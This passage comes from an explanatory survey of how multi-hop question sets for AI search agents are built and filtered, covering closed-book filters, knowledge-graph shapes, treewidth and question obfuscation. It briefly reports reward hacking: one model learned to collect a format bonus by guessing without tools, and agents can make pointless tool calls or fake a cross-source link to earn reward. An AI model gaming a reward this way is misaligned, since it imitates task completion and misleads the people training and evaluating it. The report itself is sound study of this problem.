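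As written, the closed-book condition tests only one answer, so a question whose answer the model recalls 30% of the time still passes with probability 0.7. The open-book condition may also be easier to pass than it looks, because the answer is always the central subject of the builders' starting page, and they collected the rest of the material around it. A model could sometimes pick the right name because it is the most prominent one. Passing the open-book condition also doesn't prove that a search engine would lead an agent to those pages.

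*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, describes a longer sequence of filters. The model's builders first removed every question that a reasoning model without tools answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts. Next they removed questions that an early search agent solved within a few steps. Finally, a verification agent checked the answer key and any other answers the early agent had proposed against the evidence. The builders rejected questions with wrong keys, inconsistent evidence or more than one valid answer. OpenSeeker's open-book condition does not test for other valid answers.

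### The result depends on the model

A closed-book filter removes only the questions that one particular model can answer from memory, and another model may know much more. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how large the difference can be by testing models on BrowseComp questions without any tools. It counts a question as answered if at least one of four attempts is correct, so the share of questions a model answers is also the share that a closed-book filter using that model with k = 4 would remove.

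MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions from memory, while Kimi K2.5 answered 19.7%. A builder filtering with MiniMax M2.5 would therefore have removed more than twice as many questions as one filtering with Kimi K2.5.

Newer versions of the same model also tended to answer more questions from memory. Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5%, compared with 19.7% for K2.5, and GLM-5.1 answered 23.3%, compared with 21.3% for GLM-5. The second difference is small, but both suggest that a filtered question set becomes easier to answer from memory as new models come out.

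The researchers also told the models to give their best guess when uncertain. A filter that let models say they didn't know would probably find fewer remembered answers. DeepSeek's model answered with extended reasoning switched off, while the Kimi and GLM models could reason at length first, so the comparison between developers is less reliable than the comparison between versions.

BrowseComp may be an unfavourable case because some of its answers have leaked onto the web. The researchers argue that leaks are only part of the explanation, since a model with broad enough knowledge can answer questions it has never seen. Newly written training questions can also leak after they are published. OpenSeeker published its questions and recorded attempts, and Chang and colleagues trained their model partly to imitate OpenSeeker recordings. The closed-book filter's results for those questions before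 publication may no longer hold for a model trained on the recordings.

Ageing is a more serious problem for tests than for training sets. No model that takes a test should be able to answer its questions from memory, but training questions only need to be hard to recall for the model being trained, until training ends. Chang and colleagues avoided most of the problem by filtering with the model they were about to train. Anyone using their questions to train another model would have to run the filter again with that model.

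A model can also memorize answers during training if it sees the same questions many times. This was unlikely to matter much in the Rufus-Air run, which used 32 questions per step for 40 steps, or at most 1,280 questions, fewer than the number available.

### Obscure and recent facts

Builders can also choose facts that a model is unlikely to know, such as facts about long-tail entities, which are people, places and things that few pages mention. A model learns a fact more reliably the more often it appears in the training text, so it is less likely to know about a village choirmaster than about a film star. GLM-5's builders, for example, started their questions from entities of low to medium frequency.

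Facts about obscure entities are harder to check because little is written about them. If only one page mentions a choirmaster's birthplace and that page is wrong, the answer key will be wrong too. A model may also happen to know the choirmaster, so a filter is still needed to remove questions it can answer from memory. GLM-5's builders used both obscure entities and a filter.

Another way is to use facts newer than the model's training data. LiveBrowseComp, a test built this way, contains 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on something published within the previous 90 days. The researchers collected events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They removed widely reported events because later rounds of training can add a famous event to a model within days. One question they kept leads to an eight-minute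 documentary from March 2026.

People then wrote the questions, and other people checked whether the recent clue was necessary by searching for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If the checkers found a replacement for every recent page, they discarded the question.

Every model scored below 2% without tools. Human searchers solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, so the new questions were not much harder for people. With search, however, the models scored 14 to 36 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4, for instance, fell from 72.1% to 43.2%.

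The researchers attribute this fall to the models no longer being able to rely on memory. That probably explains a large part of it, but the models that answered more from memory didn't consistently lose more points. MiniMax M2.5 answered nearly twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as GLM-5.1 did, yet its score fell 32 points and GLM-5.1's fell 34. New and obscure pages may also be harder to find with the one search service that all the models used.

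Basing a question on a recent event doesn't stop a model from guessing the answer. One LiveBrowseComp question describes a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026, connects it to a similar flaw in an email marketing tool, and asks for the year of the older flaw. The answer is 2020. A model that knows nothing about the 2026 disclosure could still guess the year in a few attempts.

The main obstacle to using this approach for training is the labour. Three people independently assessed each LiveBrowseComp question and a fourth cross-checked their results, which would be far too expensive for tens of thousands of questions. The search tool must also cover the new pages, so an old copy of Wikipedia won't work. The questions go out of date quickly, but this is a smaller problem because a builder can use them before the next model learns the facts.

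### Searching to confirm a hunch

A closed-book filter tests whether a model can name the final answer without searching. A model that fails this test can still rely mostly on memory when it is allowed to search.

Suppose a model reads the botanist question and thinks of ten plausible botanists, one of them correct, with no reason to prefer any of them. It guesses correctly 10% of the time, so the question passes an eight-attempt filter with probability 0.43. Once the model has a search engine, it can look up the names and find the right botanist after 5.5 lookups on average, without working out how the clues lead to a name. If the model thinks of 50 names instead, the question passes the filter 85% of the time, and the model can still find the answer by looking up each name, though this takes longer. The Cleopatra example, which Deng and colleagues call prior-knowledge binding, is the simplest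 case, with only one name.

A model's prior knowledge seems to shape its searches even when the model can't answer a question straight away. LiveBrowseComp traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries contained information that came from the model's own reasoning instead of a retrieved page, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. These queries aren't necessarily shortcuts, since a careful human researcher also tests hypotheses.

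In another experiment, the researchers left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the correct answer. MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with this search tool, and the average for six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and get lost when they find no confirmation. Some of the fall may instead come from how the test was set up. The closed-book instructions asked for a best guess, while the standard search instructions asked for cross-checked evidence, so an agent that found no evidence had some reason to drop its guess. Some of the remaining documents were also misleading. Either way, the models didn't simply submit the answers they remembered. During training, however, the supporting documents are normally available, so an agent that guesses correctly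 can confirm its guess and earn the full reward.

MuSiQue was stricter than more recent filters because it ran a closed-book test on every step of a chain, while they test only the final answer. A builder who knows a question's steps could still test each one, but this would discard many more questions. If a model has an independent 25% chance of knowing each of four steps, 75% of questions pass a test of the last step, but only 32% pass a test of all four. GLM-5 discards fewer questions by removing only those that an agent solves within a few steps. This helps remove questions that a model can guess, since confirming a good hunch usually takes only a few steps.

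As a safeguard, Chang and colleagues rewarded a correct answer only if the model had made at least two successful tool calls. They acknowledge that a model can make two pointless calls and then answer from memory, and they inspected recorded attempts for such cases. An earlier version of the reward included a bonus for putting the final answer in the required format, and the model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using any tools.

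### Correct recordings with a missing step

Memory causes a further problem in supervised fine-tuning. *HybridResearcher* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require both a database and the web. A typical question requires a database query to find, say, the highest-scoring photography app, then a web search for a fact about that app. The researchers had large models attempt such questions and used standard checks to keep the attempts with correct answers. In 79.5% of the attempts they kept, the model had never run a substantive database query.

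Yoon and colleagues blame memory for the 79.5%, but they also point out that a question sometimes gives away the name that the database was supposed to supply, so careless wording may explain some of it. The figure is probably also higher than it would be for ordinary search questions, because names in real databases are often famous. Checking the answers removed none of these attempts. According to Snowflake, the data company behind the project, a smaller model that imitates them learns to fake the link between the two sources. It may do so even for facts that only the larger model knew.

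To keep models from answering from memory, they invented the facts behind many of the questions. They took a name from the result of a database query and made sure that it didn't appear in the question. Then they made up facts about it, using pronounceable nonsense words for any new people or companies, and wrote documents containing those facts. They added the documents to a private search collection of 21 million pages, together with similar documents that were wrong in one detail. Finally, they ran a closed-book test, then removed the correct document and checked that the remaining ones didn't reveal the answer.

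In one example, the database query leads to Google Photos. The model must then find which company the 2025 edition of an industry report lists as the app's parent. The correct answer is the fictional Jivoka Networks. A model that relies on memory will wrongly answer Alphabet, which a longer and more authoritative-looking document in the collection also supports.

Unlike obscure or recent facts, facts about an invented company can't be in a model's memory unless it was trained on the documents. But the live web doesn't contain invented facts, so the builder has to maintain a private search collection. The Google Photos question also rewards an agent for accepting a document that contradicts correct information it has memorized. This is useful practice in reading what a source says, but it could make the agent too trusting of false pages.

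Although the agent practised on invented documents, it still improved on the live web, where its average score on BrowseComp rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. The gain may have come largely from questions about real facts, which were also part of its training.

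## How are multi-hop questions generated automatically?

Filters reject many candidate questions, so a builder who wants thousands of hard ones needs an efficient way to produce candidates. In most projects, a program collects facts into a graph whose nodes are people, places and things and whose edges are the facts connecting them. A language model then turns part of the graph into a question. The projects differ mainly in the shape of the graph and in where the facts come from.

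### From a seed to a question

Suppose a program picks a seed entity at random and gets the Corran Hill Observatory, which is invented, like everything else in this example. The program reads the observatory's page, follows its links and records seven facts:

- Ilse Vann founded the observatory.
- The firm Halden & Sons built its telescope.
- Halden & Sons also made the lens of the Skerra lighthouse.
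- The Skerra lighthouse stands in Port Amsel.
- Ilse Vann grew up in Port Amsel.
- Otto Brandt designed the observatory's dome.
- The observatory opened in 1911.

Next, the program chooses a node to be the answer, say Ilse Vann. It then selects a subgraph, meaning the facts that the question will use, and here it drops Brandt and his dome. Finally, a language model receives the six remaining facts, with an instruction to leave out the names, and writes the question:

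"An astronomer founded an observatory that opened before the First World War. The firm that built its telescope also made the lens of a lighthouse in the town where the astronomer grew up. Who was the astronomer?"

Like BrowseComp's human writers, the program chose the answer first, so producing the answer key takes no extra work. But nobody has checked yet whether another astronomer fits the description, or whether there is a faster way to find Vann than following the path in the graph.

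The same facts can produce a much easier question, such as "Who founded the observatory whose telescope came from the firm that made the lens of the Skerra lighthouse?" This question chains three facts and gives the solver a name to start from. The longer question uses a ring of five facts plus a date, and contains no names.

### Chains

A random walk is one of the simplest ways to select facts. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) walked through two existing knowledge graphs, KILT and AMiner, which store facts as connections between entities. Their program started at one entity, moved to a connected one, and continued for five to nine steps. It also collected the attributes of each entity on the path, such as dates and places. One attribute of the last entity became the answer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the question, making the details vaguer.

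The program restricted the random walk to entities with four to eight outgoing connections, because entities with many connections tend to be famous, which makes the answer predictable, and those with very few tend to be dead ends. A language model then picked the candidate most relevant to the path so far.

Lu and colleagues added the attributes because questions built from the path alone were about as easy as HotpotQA's. But attributes can create a shortcut. In a chain, the answer depends only on the last entity, so a solver who can identify that entity from its own attributes can skip every earlier step. If the question about the Skerra lighthouse also mentioned that Otto Brandt designed the observatory's dome, a solver could search for Brandt and ignore the lighthouse.

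Lu and colleagues filtered out easy questions by having GPT-4o try each one four times with basic search tools and removing any it answered correctly even once. The final set has 3,250 questions, with 1,016 for supervised fine-tuning and 2,234 for reinforcement learning. The filter removes many questions whose chains an agent can cut short but, like a closed-book filter, it also keeps questions with a wrong answer key.

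### Trees

In a tree, several clues meet at the answer, and some of them refer to things that the question describes through further clues. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, call this a hierarchical constraint satisfaction problem and define it as

H(x) = S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) ∩ H(y₁) ∩ … ∩ H(yₘ)

where x is the question, c₁ to cₖ are its direct clues, S(c) is the set of entities that satisfy clue c, and y₁ to yₘ are sub-questions. The formula needs a little interpretation. If x asks for a person and y₁ asks for a university, the two sets have no members in common. H(y₁) therefore has to mean everything connected to the sub-question's answer in the stated way, for example all of that university's graduates.

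Without sub-questions, the formula describes an ordinary multi-constraint question. One of their examples gives three clues to Alan Turing: a doctorate from Princeton in 1938, birth in London and a degree from Cambridge. If the question describes Cambridge instead of naming it, the solver has to identify the university first, and the question becomes a small tree. If each level has only one sub-question and no other clues, the tree is a chain.

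Two language-model agents build the trees for the InfoSeek dataset. A planner decides where the tree should grow, and a browser reads web pages and extracts facts. They start from a Wikipedia entity, which becomes the answer. They then either give an entity enough clues to identify it without its name, or extend a branch by following a link to a new entity. Once the tree is large enough, a model writes the question. This produced 52,138 questions for $571.80, or about one cent each. About 92% of the questions have trees with four to six nodes.

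Xia and colleagues recognise that one or a few clues may be enough to identify the answer, which leaves the rest of the tree unused. They therefore require that no clue's set of candidates contain another clue's set. This rules out any clue that identifies the answer by itself, because its only candidate is the answer, which is also in every other clue's set. But the rule still allows two clues out of four to identify the answer. It is also hard to enforce, since no program can list every candidate for a clue such as "born in London".

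Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, concentrate on where the names appear in a tree. They write each question in set notation before putting it into words. The basic unit is

R(V) = {u : u stands in relation R to some member of V}

If R is the relation "born in", R({1990s}) is everyone born in the 1990s. One of their examples asks for players who were active in the 2004–05 season at an East German football team founded in 1966. Leaving out a further condition on the year of birth, it becomes

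T = R_plays-for(T₁) ∩ (R_active-in({2004}) ∪ R_active-in({2005}))

T₁ = R_founded-in({1966}) ∩ R_is-a({East German football team})

T₁ is the sub-question about the team, and the relation "plays for" connects it to the players. Xia and colleagues' formula lacks this connection. Tao and colleagues also prove that R(S₁) ∪ R(S₂) = R(S₁ ∪ S₂), so they can merge the two years into one value. Every question then becomes a plain list of conditions that must all hold, which a language model can read and edit fairly easily.

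The notation does not prevent every error. In the published example, the question asks for a player "born in 90s", but the formula allows any birth year from 1900 to 1999.

Its main benefit is that it makes two faults easy to spot. The first is a connection between two things that the question already names, such as a statement that the football club Dynamo Berlin is based in Berlin. This makes the question longer but adds nothing to the search. The second is a name or value attached to the answer, or to something close to it, which lets a solver start there and skip the rest.

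To avoid both, Tao and colleagues expand a question only at its outer edge. Their program takes a name there, looks up facts about it, and replaces it with a sub-question. For example, "Who founded the observatory with the Halden & Sons telescope?" becomes "Who founded the observatory whose telescope came from the firm that made the Skerra lighthouse's lens?" The next round replaces the lighthouse's name. Each round moves the names further from the answer, which stays the same.

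A model also tries to answer each new sub-question from memory, and the program rejects those the model gets right. This resembles MuSiQue's test of every step, except that the model gets only one attempt. Another check tests only whether the replaced name is the right type of thing for the sub-question, not whether it is the correct answer. A sub-question about a lens maker could therefore pass even if it described a different lens maker. The project began with 18,000 seed questions and ended with 5,000 recorded attempts. It kept only attempts that reached the recorded answer, which probably removed some of the broken questions.

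### Pages that link to each other

Du and colleagues base the structure of each OpenSeeker question on the links between web pages. Their program starts at a randomly chosen seed page and follows its outgoing links to collect more pages. Answering the question must require several of the connections between the entities on these pages, and the builders can make it harder by collecting more pages. They produced 10,300 English samples from about 68 gigabytes of English web data and 1,400 Chinese samples from about 9 gigabytes of Chinese data.

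Real links give a builder a practically unlimited supply of connected facts and reduce the need for the language model to invent any. But every collected page is one link away from a page about the answer, and a page that links to another usually mentions it and often explains the connection. If the seed page is Ilse Vann's biography, it probably mentions the observatory, its telescope and Port Amsel, so a solver who finds the biography can confirm much of the question without opening another page. Deng and colleagues call this evidence co-coverage, and this way of collecting pages makes it more likely.

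### Cycles

Growing a graph outward from a seed tends to produce trees, because the program attaches each new entity to one it has already found. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for extra connections between entities, which create cycles. In the observatory graph, one such connection is that Vann grew up in Port Amsel. Without it, Port Amsel would be the end of a branch.

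When a question contains no names, a cycle means the solver has to guess a starting point and can only check it at the end. For example, the solver might start with a lighthouse, find the maker of its lens, then an observatory with a telescope by the same maker, then the observatory's founder. Only the last step, checking where the founder grew up, shows whether the solver chose the right lighthouse. If not, it has to go back and try another.

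Li and colleagues extract subgraphs from this denser graph by random walks and keep a collection with many different shapes. They also vary the position of the answer, placing it sometimes at the end of a branch and sometimes within a cycle. An agent trained on questions whose answer is always in the same position might learn a search routine that fails on other questions.

*REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang et al., 2026) measures how entangled a graph is by its treewidth. Finding the treewidth involves sorting the entities into overlapping groups and linking the groups into a tree. Any two connected entities must share at least one group, and all the groups that contain a given entity must be connected within the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group in the arrangement that keeps the largest group as small as possible.

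In a chain, groups of two are enough, so the treewidth is 1. The five-entity ring in the observatory question needs groups of three:

1. Vann, the observatory and the firm
2. Vann, the firm and the lighthouse
3. Vann, the lighthouse and Port Amsel

Its treewidth is therefore 2. Vann is in all three groups because a solver working through them has to remember a candidate for her until the last connection confirms it or rules it out. Four entities that are all connected to one another have a treewidth of 3.

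Chu and colleagues estimate the amount of reasoning required as roughly N × dᵏ⁺¹, where N is the number of steps, d is the number of candidates at each step and k is the treewidth. With five steps and ten candidates, that gives 500 for a chain, 5,000 for a ring and 50,000 for four fully connected entities. These estimates apply to a solver that tests every combination, but a search agent tests far fewer because one good query can eliminate most candidates at once.

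Treewidth also doesn't reflect what the solver already knows. Chu and colleagues' example of a treewidth of 3 or more describes a technology company's co-founder who lost a power struggle in the mid-1980s and started a new company, whose technology his old company later bought. Many readers will immediately think of Steve Jobs.

They do account for another weakness, that a single long article may contain every fact in the graph. Their second measure, minimum source dispersion, is the smallest number of documents that together contain all the necessary information, and their program aims for high values of both measures. Dispersion resembles the quantity M in Deng and colleagues' framework, but M is calculated for a set of clues that identifies the answer. Dispersion covers the whole graph, so a question whose facts are spread over six documents can still contain one clue that gives the answer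 away.

To build the graphs, Chu and colleagues start from Wikipedia entities whose pages are neither very short nor very long. They add facts from linked web pages and from Wikidata, a free database connected to Wikipedia. A language model then adds more connections. Because the graphs are expensive to build, they generate many questions from each one. They also rewrite some clues so that an agent can't resolve them by reading text alone. For example, they might replace a city's name with "the city about two hours' drive west of" another place, so the agent has to use a map service to identify it.

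One of their filters may work against this. To check that the web supports the answer, it enters the whole question into a search engine and discards the question if the answer isn't in the snippets of the first 50 results. But this means that, for every question that survives, one query was enough to bring up the answer, even if the agent still has to recognise it among 50 results.

Human checkers judged more than 85% of 500 sampled questions to be sound. The project's planned release consists of 10,000 recorded attempts at text questions, 5,000 recorded attempts at questions with images, and 1,000 text questions for reinforcement learning.

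### How FORT builds its graph

Deng and colleagues designed their method, FORT, around the four shortcut risks they had identified, and they gave the choice of facts as much attention as the shape of the graph.

1. **Choose a root.** The program picks a specific entity from broad Wikidata categories, preferring long-tail entities, especially those without an English Wikipedia page. A quick search removes any with too little written about them.
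2. **Look for a seed cycle.** Deng and colleagues searched Wikidata in advance for small cycles of connected entities and discarded those that ran through heavily connected hubs. If one of the remaining cycles contains the root, the graph starts from it. Otherwise it starts from the root alone. A cycle allows the question to describe entities through their relations to one another, without naming them.
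3. **Collect facts from different kinds of source.** These are Wikidata, ordinary web pages, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps. The program spreads the facts about the root over several of them where it can, so that no single page supports them all.
4. **Check and select.** The program rejects facts that contradict other evidence or belong to a different entity with a similar name. A language model then chooses facts that reveal little by themselves. For Marie Curie, it would prefer "worked at a university in France" to her Nobel Prizes in two different fields.
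5. **Expand.** Each selected fact can bring in a new entity, for which the program repeats steps 3 and 4, always continuing with the entity furthest from the root. It stops at four steps from the root or after adding 20 entities.

If every entity brought in two new ones, four steps from the root alone would add 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 entities. The graph would therefore reach the limit of 20 before completing the fourth step.

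A language model then chooses the answer and a subgraph and writes the question. The final training set contains 40,000 successful attempts.

In FORT's published algorithm, each new entity connects to only one existing entity. The graph therefore has only the seed cycle, with branches growing from it, and its treewidth is at most 2. By that measure, FORT's graphs are simpler than the most entangled ones Chu and colleagues describe.

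### Facts that nobody has written down

FORT also makes new facts out of the ones it collects. Deng and colleagues use four kinds of these derived facts.

| Kind | What the program finds | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attribute | One page says that a singer performed at a certain hall, and another says that a violinist did | The singer and the violinist performed at the same venue |
| Count | A film's cast list, and separate records of the awards each actor won | The film features at least two winners of a certain award |
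| Numerical relation | A scientist was born in 1950, and her adviser in 1927 | Her adviser is 23 years older than she is |
| Fact read out of a text | The full lyrics of a song | A certain word appears at least three times in the song |

A derived fact, which comes from comparing other facts, is less likely to be on the web than an ordinary fact because few people have a reason to make any particular comparison. A hundred facts can form 4,950 pairs, and hardly any of those pairs will have a page that discusses both facts. A search for the derived fact therefore usually finds nothing, and the solver has to look up the separate facts and combine them.

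There are exceptions. The hall's website may list everyone who performed there, and reviews of a famous film may well mention how many award winners are in it. Derived facts should therefore work best for obscure entities, which FORT tends to select anyway. "At least two winners" is also safer wording than "exactly two" because it remains true if the program overlooked a third.

When Deng and colleagues left out derived facts and kept the rest of the method the same, the average number of retrieval calls in successful attempts fell from 92.3 to 78.6, and the agent's accuracy rose slightly, from 64.2% to 67.3%. Leaving out the preference for long-tail entities similarly lowered the number of calls, to 76.4, and raised the share of successful attempts in which the agent named the answer before finding it, from 12.7% to 15.3%.

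### Removing redundant paths

In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the graph after a model has written the question. Their 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, test search agents, but a builder could check training questions the same way.

One language model drafts a question from facts that became available in 2026. A second model converts the question into a graph with three kinds of operation. Projection follows a relation, for example from a prize to its winners. Intersection keeps the items that two sets share, and complement keeps the items outside a set. Standard graph software then checks for isolated parts, which don't help find the answer, and for bypasses, which are paths to the answer that skip part of the reasoning. The first model receives the results as instructions for its next draft. This continues for at least five rounds, until the graph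 has at least five edges and no isolated parts or bypasses.

This order helps because the graph comes from the question's wording rather than the builder's plan. If the writer of the observatory question had carelessly added that Vann grew up in Port Amsel, the new graph would contain a named town linked directly to the answer.

With tools, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of the English questions correctly, compared with 9.0% without them. Human checkers fully approved 87.8% of a sample of 400 questions. The whole process took about 40,000 GPU-hours, or 50 per finished question, while InfoSeek's questions cost about a cent each. Much of that time probably went to finding and confirming recent facts and to drafts that Wang and colleagues later discarded, so the graph check itself may need little GPU time.

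### Why the shape is not enough

To compare the datasets, Deng and colleagues tested the same agent, based on Qwen3.5-397B, on 200 questions from each. They counted the retrieval calls in successful attempts and recorded the answer hit time, the first round in which the correct answer appears in the results or the model's own text. One round can include several calls, so the last two columns below have different units.

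| Questions from | Shape of the evidence | Accuracy | Retrieval calls | Answer hit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Tree | 97.5% | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | Chain with attributes | 94.0% | 47.7 | 15.5 |
| Du and colleagues | Linked pages | 67.5% | 84.7 | 9.3 |
| Chu and colleagues | Graph with added cycles | 59.5% | 92.1 | 18.7 |
| Deng and colleagues | One cycle with branches | 60.5% | 141.0 | 46.9 |

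The agent solved the tree questions with less than half as many calls as the chain questions, even though trees look more complex. The questions from linked pages took far more calls than the chains, but the answer appeared earlier. With a stronger agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it appeared after 2.5 rounds on average, although a successful attempt took 50.2 calls. Much of the work on these questions therefore came after the answer appeared, as one would expect if a page about the answer covers many of the clues.

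The datasets in the table differ in their sources, wording, filters and the models that wrote them, as well as in graph shape, so the table can't isolate the effect of shape. FORT leads partly because Deng and colleagues revised their drafts using the same measurements. But if shape alone determined the amount of searching, FORT's single cycle would probably not lead denser graphs by so much.

A graph contains only the facts its builder collected, but an agent can use anything its search tool finds. If an obituary of Ilse Vann mentioned both the telescope and the lighthouse lens, one search could be enough to solve the whole ring, as happened with the Harrow Bay question once a newspaper profile contained every fact. The treewidth would still be 2, and a check for bypasses would miss the shortcut because the obituary isn't in the graph.

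The shape also doesn't show how revealing each clue is. If the builder replaced "opened before the First World War" with "the only observatory ever built inside a working salt mine", the graph would have the same nodes and edges, but a solver could find the observatory immediately and look up its founder. Conversely, a plain chain of three facts may take dozens of searches if each fact is on a hard-to-find page.

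## How does obfuscation defeat keyword search, and what does it cost?

Choosing hard-to-combine facts achieves little if the question contains a name the agent can search for. Builders therefore also obfuscate the question by replacing names, dates and numbers with vaguer descriptions that are still true.

### Removing the searchable words

The table uses an invented example, the Corran Hill Observatory. It starts with a plain question and removes one searchable detail at a time. The intended answer is always Ilse Vann.

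| Wording | Most useful direct query |
|---|---|
| Who founded the Corran Hill Observatory, which opened in 1911 with a telescope by Halden & Sons? | The observatory's name, which leads straight to the founder |
| Who founded the observatory that opened in 1911 with a telescope by Halden & Sons? | The telescope maker's name and the year |
| Who founded the observatory that opened in 1911 with a telescope by a firm that also made lighthouse lenses? | "Observatory opened 1911", which gives a list to check |
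| Who founded the observatory that opened shortly before the First World War with a telescope by a firm that also made lighthouse lenses? | None that leads to a short list |

In the last version, searching for "shortly before the First World War" is little help, because a page about the observatory would give the date as 1911. A search engine that matches meaning as well as words may do better, but many observatories opened in those years.

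The answer is still easy to confirm, because an agent that has found Corran Hill can see that 1911 was shortly before the war. But the last version may also fit another observatory, since more than one firm could have made both telescopes and lighthouse lenses. To rule that out, the builder has to add another weak clue, such as a lighthouse in the town where the founder grew up.

The rewrite combines two operations that Deng and colleagues treat separately. In the first, FORT's question writer replaces the names of intermediate entities with phrases such as "the artist" or "the institution", which lengthens the dependency chain. The second makes the remaining names, dates and numbers less exact, so that they are less useful as search terms and each clue fits more candidates.

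According to *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025), the builders of the ASearcher agent use "injection", which replaces a name with facts about it, and "fuzzing", which makes a specific description more general. Du and colleagues obfuscate the entities in their graph, then rewrite the question to match, which preserves the connections between the facts.

### Five ways to blur a value

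Deng and colleagues use a language model to write the questions, and it chooses among five obfuscation methods based on each value's type, distinctiveness and role in the question. The last column below shows how many values still fit each example.

| Method | Original | Blurred version | Values that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader category | Harvard University | An Ivy League university in the United States | 8 |
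| Wider range | 1863 | The second half of the nineteenth century | 50 |
| Description of form | September 9 | A date whose month and day use the same number | 12 |
| Arithmetic encoding | 42 years old | An age that is a multiple of six | 16 below the age of 100 |
| Exclusion of alternatives | Wednesday | A weekday that is not Monday | 4 |

Some of these blurs are weak. An agent can try all eight Ivy League universities, so that description adds a few queries at most. Arithmetic encoding can be much stronger. Another of their examples describes 17,921 as a five-digit prime whose digits sum to 20, which fits hundreds of numbers. Hardly any page will describe the number this way, so an agent can use the clue only to check a number it has already found.

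How many candidates a description excludes can also depend on definitions. To obfuscate Canada, Deng and colleagues describe it as a country in North America that doesn't border Mexico. About twenty countries fit if North America includes Central America and the Caribbean, but a reader who takes it to mean Canada, the United States and Mexico will identify Canada immediately.

### Rewriting thousands of questions

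In WebSailor, Li and colleagues obscured details more simply, turning exact dates into periods such as "the early 2010s", reducing a founder's name to the initial F, and describing a market share as less than 1%. OpenAI's o4-mini, equipped with browsing tools, answered 47.3% of the resulting questions, compared with 90.2% of the training questions for an earlier agent, WebDancer. More than half of the successful attempts at WebDancer's questions took two tool calls, and almost none took more than ten. WebSailor's questions often took more than five calls, and some took more than twenty.

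These figures don't isolate the effect of obfuscation, because WebSailor's questions also came from more densely connected graphs. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing questions before and after obfuscation. Liu and colleagues gave a language model a seed entity from Wikipedia and told it to explore the web and write a difficult question from what it found. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 86.6% of these first drafts correctly, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the dates, places, names and other revealing details left in the questions.

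They then had a model rewrite each question in up to five rounds, using three kinds of edit:

1. Remove a description, especially when several descriptions lead to the answer.
2. Make a date, place, name or other detail vaguer.
3. Search for a different way to describe something that the question names.

Earlier methods usually made a question harder by adding information, which lengthened it each time, but Liu and colleagues mostly removed information. Their published example asks in which minute a player scored the winning goal of an English FA Cup final. The first draft identified the match through a man who refereed a World Cup game with a record attendance and was chairman of the club that beat Manchester United 26 years after that game. The rewrite drops the attendance record and the 26 years, and calls Manchester United a "First Division giant".

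On the rewritten questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 67.1%, and its average number of tool-use rounds rose from 7.9 to 9.9. It failed about two and a half times as often but used only about a quarter more rounds. Some of the added failures probably come from harder searches, but others may come from questions that the rewriting made ambiguous. The rewriting model has instructions to keep each answer unique, but it may not always succeed.

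The same model answered only 35.0% of WebSailor's questions, in 8.2 rounds on average. It failed far more often than on WebExplorer's questions, with slightly less searching. Part of the explanation is that some of WebSailor's questions have no unique answer, as Li and colleagues found when they inspected them. They guarantee only that the recorded answer satisfies every clue, so an agent that finds another answer satisfying every clue gets no reward.

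Vague questions are also hard to proofread. One of the two examples in the WebSailor paper asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but the printed answer is the Rue de Rivoli, a street in Paris. The mistake may have been made in preparing the paper, but nothing in the question's wording would alert a reader to it unless they already knew the piece.

Obfuscation can lengthen searches. When Deng and colleagues left out only the blurring of exact values, the agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.8% and the correct answer appeared after 9.3 rounds instead of 16.1.

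### When a searchable detail survives

If a rewrite misses even one searchable phrase, keyword search can still find the answer. The forestry-union question disguised Jack Munro's union and city but quoted his public statement. A builder could have fixed this by saying only that he had commented on the new labour law.

WebExplorer's rewritten football question may have a similar problem. It no longer names Manchester United, but it adds that the monarch never attended "such an occasion" again. An agent that guesses the occasion is an FA Cup final can search for the last one the Queen attended and ignore the clue about the World Cup referee. It also says the referee "guided" the winning club, which sounds more like a manager than a chairman and could send an agent after the wrong person.

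The first of Deng and colleagues' two published repairs deals with a surviving shortcut. The question asks for the director of a film and describes its plot, its running time and its composer, who plays a keyboard instrument. It also mentions an aviation incident from the same year. The original draft said that the Soviet Union shot down the target and that the incident began at an institution with four runways. These details identified the incident, which revealed the film's year. Few films from that year would also match the running time, a three-digit number of minutes whose digits sum to 10.

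The repaired version reveals only that "a certain country" shot down the target during the Cold War and that the incident began at an international airport. The digits of the running time now sum to a multiple of 5, which doubles the number of possible running times between 100 and 199 minutes from ten to twenty. Most of the added difficulty probably comes from no longer knowing the year. Many film composers play the piano, so with a weaker link to the year, the question also depends more on the plot to exclude other films.

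Heavier obfuscation does not always delay the answer. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) applies it at three levels. The lightest replaces "Beijing" with "the capital of China", for example. The middle level removes proper names, exact dates and specific places for one or two key entities. The heaviest removes all identifying names and puts the remaining descriptions in long, complicated sentences. Deng and colleagues compared seven datasets and found that the Qwen3.5-397B agent had its lowest success rate, 49.5%, on DeepResearch-9K. But in successful attempts the correct answer appeared after 3.4 rounds on average, earlier than in any other dataset, and in 27.3% of those attempts the agent named the answer before finding it. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a question requires a long search.

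### When a second answer fits

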